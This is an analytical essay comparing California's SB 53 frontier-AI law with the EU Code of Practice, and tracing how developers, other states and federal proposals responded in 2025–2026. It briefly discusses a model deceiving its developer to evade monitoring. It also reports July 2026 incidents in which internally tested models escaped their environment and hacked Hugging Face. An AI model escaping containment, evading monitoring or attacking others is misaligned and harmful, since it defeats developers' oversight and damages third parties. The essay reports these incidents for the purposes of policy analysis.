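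Employees who work on these risks may report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers without retaliation. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

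Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, and only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 repeats one weakness of SB 1047 by not limiting its rules to developers that do business in California. This matters less now because SB 53 doesn't forbid anyone to release a model, in California or elsewhere. A court would have to weigh the burden of writing and publishing documents, which is much smaller than the burden Andreessen Horowitz complained of in 2024. The legislature also acted on the complaint about a patchwork of rules within California, by having SB 53 override any rules on this subject that the state's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025.

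### Side by side

The fines in the EU column come from the AI Act, since the Code has no penalties of its own.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue test | EU |
| Risks covered | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, unsupervised crime or loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and others the developer identifies | EU |
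| What is published | The framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | California |
| What goes to the regulator | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Full framework, full model reports and incident reports | EU |
| Outside evaluation | Not required; large developers must disclose how far they used it | Required, with exceptions | EU |
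| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU |

SB 53 and the EU rules differ most in their fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission could fine a developer with $10 billion in turnover up to $300 million. California can seek at most $1 million per violation under SB 53, so it would need to prove 300 separate violations to reach that sum.

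The EU Code of Practice requires outside evaluation, but a developer can skip it if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. California has no equivalent requirement.

Which regime is stricter on incident reporting depends on the incident. If hackers steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a signatory to the Code must tell the AI Office within five days, but SB 53 counts a theft as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and the developer catches it before any harm, the developer must report it to California within 15 days. The Code's deadlines apply only once there has been a breach or some other harm. SB 53 also requires developers to report imminent danger within 24 hours, while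 the Code's shortest deadline is two days.

The EU's advantage was also partly theoretical until August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine began. California could enforce SB 53 from January 1 of that year, so for seven months only SB 53, the weaker law, was backed by penalties.

### Three readings of who leads

Most commentators who welcomed SB 53 as influential were thinking mainly of the United States. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* makes the national claim in its title. Jon Iwry, in Wharton's *SB 53*, called the law a California effect and an "American version of the Brussels effect", with influence across the country "if not overseas as well". In a signing statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom spoke of shaping policy "beyond our borders" in the absence of a federal framework.

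On January 7, 2026, Mark Jacobsen, a partner at the Singapore law firm TSMP, extended the term "Sacramento Effect" to California's influence on the whole world. He argued in *California Dreaming* that AI companies cannot split their core models between markets, so they will adopt the strictest rules that matter commercially, and that in many cases those will be California's.

Jacobsen supported this partly with the mistaken claim that SB 53 makes developers submit to third-party audits. An earlier draft required annual audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but legislators removed them before passage. Without the audits, Jacobsen's own mechanism favours Brussels, because the EU has the stricter rule in five of the table's six rows, including the testing that a developer cannot easily confine to one market. He also cited the risk of litigation in California,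 but the $1,000 private claims he described come from SB 243, a separate law on companion chatbots. Private citizens cannot sue for SB 53's penalties.

Singer and Phillips-Robins make a better case for California than Jacobsen did. They name California and the US federal government as the two governments with the greatest capacity to bind frontier developers, because of where the companies are. (Singer was also a lead writer of the California Report.) But Bradford's theory would rank the EU first because its market is larger, and California's $1 million penalty is smaller than the EU's 3 percent of turnover, even for companies based in California. California does lead on publication, and readers everywhere can see what it makes developers publish.

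Other commentators thought European rules were influencing California. PYMNTS wrote in August 2025 that American state capitals might soon feel the Brussels effect, but it was relying on OpenAI's letter, and California declined the letter's request. The law firm Morrison Foerster made the argument after SB 53 took effect, in MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, by matching four California laws to articles of the AI Act. Its strongest examples concern subjects outside SB 53. California requires developers to publish information about training data, as the EU does, and it postponed a law on labelling AI-generated content to August 2, 2026, the date then set for the EU's equivalent.

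The firm's match between SB 53 and the EU AI Act is loose. It lists four articles, on subjects such as the classification of high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct, but omits Article 55, which sets the duties for models with systemic risk. Even a close match would not prove that California copied the EU. SB 53's findings credit the California Report and the frameworks that leading developers had already published voluntarily, and do not mention the EU.

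The two texts also drew on some of the same experts. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, reviewed a draft of the California Report, and Anka Reuel worked on both documents. Anderljung had also co-written the 2022 forecast of a Brussels effect for AI. Shared experts and a shared starting point in company practice explain the resemblance at least as well as European influence does.

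European commitments could still become enforceable in California through a company's own framework. Suppose a developer writes one framework for both governments and promises in it to hire outside evaluators, because the Code requires them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so California's attorney general could sue if the developer broke that promise, even if it had made the promise only to comply with the Code.

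Haley Fine, a privacy lawyer at the broadcaster SiriusXM, thought the laws too different for such comparisons. Fine's opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, compares SB 53 with the whole AI Act. An employer that screens job applicants with AI, for example, may have duties under the Act but none under SB 53. This is a good reason for most businesses to ignore SB 53. For the few companies that train frontier models, however, the relevant comparison is with the Code, which Fine does not discuss. SB 53 and the Code overlap heavily, and Fine advises companies subject to both SB 53 and the Act to build one programme for both.

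Each set of rules also leaves room to adjust to the other. In several places, the Code requires methods that are at least "state of the art", and it defines "best practice" as what developers of frontier models accept as working best. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards and industry best practice. If California makes every large developer publish its methods, the AI Office can see when one has fallen behind its rivals, so California's disclosure rule could raise the standard the EU expects.

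The thresholds could also change. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Its recommendations must take into account thresholds in international standards and align with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. The legislature would still have to vote on any change, and the instruction does not mention the EU's 10^25 threshold.

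## 2026: what developers and other governments did once SB 53 applied

Shortly before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework written for both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. If California or the EU was setting the rules for frontier developers, these documents should reflect it.

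### Tracing the companies' rules to their sources

OpenAI uses one text for two purposes. In California it is the complete safety framework that SB 53 makes the company publish. In the EU it is the public summary of the fuller framework that the AI Office receives. Several provisions in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* have a recognisable origin:

| Provision | Closest source |
|---|---|
| Severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | SB 53 |
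| Loss of control includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them | SB 53 |
| OpenAI publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | SB 53 |
| Harmful manipulation is a risk category | EU Code |
| OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models | EU Code |
| Capability levels help decide which safeguards a model needs | Company policies from 2023 onwards |

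The best evidence of European influence is how developers' safety policies treat manipulation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves it out, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) did not list it among the categories in OpenAI's older safety policy. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced its framework in December 2025, but by July 2026 it described the same framework as covering "harmful manipulation". Google DeepMind's policy already covered manipulation in 2025, though Google has also signed the Code.

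But OpenAI's addition is thin. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no capability levels for it, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A developer can vary such monitoring by region far more easily than it can retrain a model.

Much of the rest is older than SB 53 or the Code. Since September 2023 Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI credits METR with first proposing such policies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's own policy covered biological weapons, hacking and escape from human control by April 2025. The Code and SB 53 both drew on policies like these, and the companies then wrote new documents to comply. METR (2025) published a sample framework that drew first on the Code and second on what existing company policies had in common. When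 a provision has passed from company policies into the Code or SB 53 and back, its wording can't show which government, if any, caused a developer to follow it.

SB 53 can also matter without changing what companies write. Anthropic argued for the law on the grounds that it turned existing practices into duties, so no developer could quietly drop them under competitive pressure. For example, OpenAI's framework commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. SB 53 doesn't itself ban such deployments, but it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so California's attorney general could probably sue if OpenAI released a model that the company itself had judged too dangerous. It would be much harder to win a case arguing that OpenAI had judged the risk too leniently.

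The Code's requirement for outside evaluators has not become enforceable in California by this route, because OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

Evidence of a de facto effect would be a developer starting to do something that only one of the laws requires, for models or customers that law does not reach. In places, OpenAI instead treats the jurisdictions separately. Its promise to update a model report when the risks change covers only models "subject to the EU AI Act", and it makes one company responsible for compliance in the United States and another, in Ireland, responsible for the EU. This resembles the American websites in Frankenreiter's study more than a carmaker with one production line. Publication reaches readers everywhere, but both companies had published safety policies before any law required it. Better evidence would be a developer that published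 nothing before 2026 and then began to, or one that tested for manipulation in a model it never offered in Europe.

### New York and Illinois

The evidence of copying is much clearer among legislatures. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so its early drafts show what New York's legislators wanted before they had a Californian law to copy. At various stages, the drafts covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, required outside audits, and banned developers from deploying high-risk models.

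According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the final version of New York's RAISE Act has California's $500 million revenue test, 50-death threshold and loss-of-control category, but no longer includes audits or a ban on deployment. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which other states' bills quickly moved towards a less controversial law once one existed. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours against California's usual 15 days, but dropped its protections for whistleblowers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

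In Vogel's history of car exhaust, other governments raised their standards by copying California, whereas New York weakened its AI bill by moving to California's approach, which relies on disclosure. In November 2025, before that change, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had praised the New York bill for requiring reasonable safety measures, and complained that SB 53 would let a company announce that it did "essentially nothing" about these risks. Industry opposition may explain the change just as well as California's example does, but SB 53 gave opponents of the stricter bill a finished law to point to.

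Illinois went further than California with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. It requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, a requirement that California and New York had both considered and dropped. Its definitions, requirements and enforcement are otherwise nearly identical to those in the California and New York laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Among the whistleblower rules, the clearer addition is access to a hotline run by the Illinois attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates as an addition, but SB 53 already required both. Developers sell the same models in Illinois and California, so they will probably follow Illinois's rules on audits.

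CSIS also compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI: six state bills, the Code's safety chapter, companies' promises at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a written safety framework, some form of publication, an assessment of risks, and measures to reduce them. The EU covers more models, more risks, and more kinds of harm than any state law. The agreement among the nine is less significant than it appears, because six are state bills that borrowed from each other and a seventh is a company's advice to legislators.

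CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains the agreement. It calls the process "coevolution" because the companies and experts involved on each side of the Atlantic overlap. Laura Caroli, who co-wrote the analysis, advises a political group in the European Parliament and had no obvious reason to play down the EU's role. If CSIS is right, California gave other states a politically acceptable text but not most of the ideas in it.

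That text has found some support on the political right. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

There is no evidence that a foreign legislature has modelled a law on SB 53. CSIS names none, though it did not set out to look for one, and the EU law in its comparison is older than California's. OpenAI's Chris Lehane did not name one either when he wrote about the states' global importance in July 2026, though he had good reason to.

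### Reverse federalism

In 2025 Lehane had asked California to accept the European Code in place of its own rules, but a year later he wanted other states to copy California. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes this strategy as "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. Lehane said states should agree on published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and warned them against adding much else.

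Lehane also claimed that these laws were laying the foundation for a US-led global framework. His plan depends on federal legislation, which would give American negotiators something to offer other governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed an international forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules. While Bradford's theory relies on access to customers, Altman's forum would rely on foreign customers wanting American models. Only the federal government can readily withhold those models. CSIS reports that it did so in June 2026, with an export directive that blocked non-US citizens' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable. If Lehane's plan worked, the federal government would get other countries to follow rules that began in California.

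Critics can reasonably object that OpenAI is choosing a standard it already meets. Anthropic said that SB 53 formalised what responsible developers were already doing, and OpenAI did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, noted that OpenAI's president was meanwhile helping to fund a super PAC, a political group that may spend without limit on elections, to promote a national law overriding the states. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who worked on SB 53 for the advocacy group Encode, thought even the name was exaggerated: "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me."

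The objection does not fit everything OpenAI supports, since Lehane endorsed Illinois's requirement for a yearly independent audit, which OpenAI's own framework does not include. It fits better as a complaint about how strict state laws can get. When states copy one another's laws, the weakest developers may have to catch up with common practice, but a state that wants to require more than that has to depart from what the other states are doing.

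### The incidents of July 2026

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. The Next Web reported that none of these incidents triggered SB 53. The law treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. It is unclear whether the EU Code's deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches would cover an unreleased model that attacks another company.

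On August 21 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls. California's legislative session was in its final days, and Politico doubted that the changes could pass in time.

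The request would have created a new legal duty, so it counts against the view that OpenAI wanted only rules that placed no burden on it. But OpenAI had already disclosed its own incident, and such a reporting rule would matter most for a developer that preferred not to disclose incidents.

### Models below the threshold

SB 53 has a larger gap in its definition of a frontier model. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a later clarification noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), so these models would still fall below SB 53's threshold, which counts the later stages of training.

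If one of Anthropic's models took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, it would be at half of California's threshold and five times the EU's. California would not require Anthropic to produce a transparency report or a summary of catastrophic risks for that model, but the EU would apply its heavier duties for systemic risk.

Anthropic remains subject to SB 53 as long as at least one of its models has passed 10^26, which the word "most" implies. Some Claude models may fall below 10^25, since Anthropic said that many used considerably less than 10^26. The European Commission can still designate those models as carrying systemic risk, a power California lacks. A draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general propose ways to deal with smaller developers that created substantial risk, but legislators removed that provision.

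Outside estimates point to the same gap. According to CSIS, by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the EU's threshold covers roughly six times as many models as California's. The exact counts are uncertain, because Anthropic says people usually overestimate the compute behind its models.

Andreessen Horowitz had warned in 2024 that rising compute use would soon make many start-ups subject to rules with a threshold of 10^26 operations. By 2026, however, one of the leading developers was releasing frontier models trained with less compute than that, because developers had learned to get more from each operation. Josephson had expected compute rules to miss some models for a different reason, which was that developers could sell half-trained models in the strict market.

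Anthropic publishes a detailed safety document (a system card) with each new model family. SB 53 can't be the reason it does so for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which fall below the law's threshold. The reason must be habit, reputation or the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. California can revisit its threshold soon, since the first official recommendation on SB 53's definitions is due by January 1, 2027. If the legislature lowered the threshold to 10^25, California would be following the EU.

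### Preemption and enforcement

In December 2025, President Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI by executive order. The order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override the states' laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, states were legislating more on AI.

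On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). CSIS found that the draft's rules for frontier models rest on the same core duties as the state laws. The draft also borrows a scheme from Virginia and Connecticut in which independent organisations verify AI systems, although California had considered something similar in SB 813, a 2025 bill to let approved private bodies certify AI models, and a related state register of AI auditors in AB 1405.

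The Obernolte–Trahan draft would adopt much of California's approach to frontier AI in SB 53, but would take away the state's power to improve on it for three years. Congress, by contrast, let California keep tightening its car-emission rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Anthropic took a similar position in its policy proposals, arguing that Congress should override the states only if it enacts a rigorous regime, and only on the specific subjects that the regime covers.

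Supporters of preemption think the opposite mistake is more likely. When Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a federal framework in the autumn, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal law would help only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules.

California, New York and Illinois have prepared for a federal law that does not mention preemption. All three let developers meet some state duties by following a comparable federal standard. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits. In *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects these clauses to make it harder to argue that a future federal law displaces the state laws by implication. The clauses would not help against a federal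 law that expressly overrides state laws.

No higher legislature can preempt the EU's rules. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine developers, including those whose models fall between the European and Californian thresholds. Four months is a short time to investigate a company and fine it, and developers of older models still have until August 2027 to comply.
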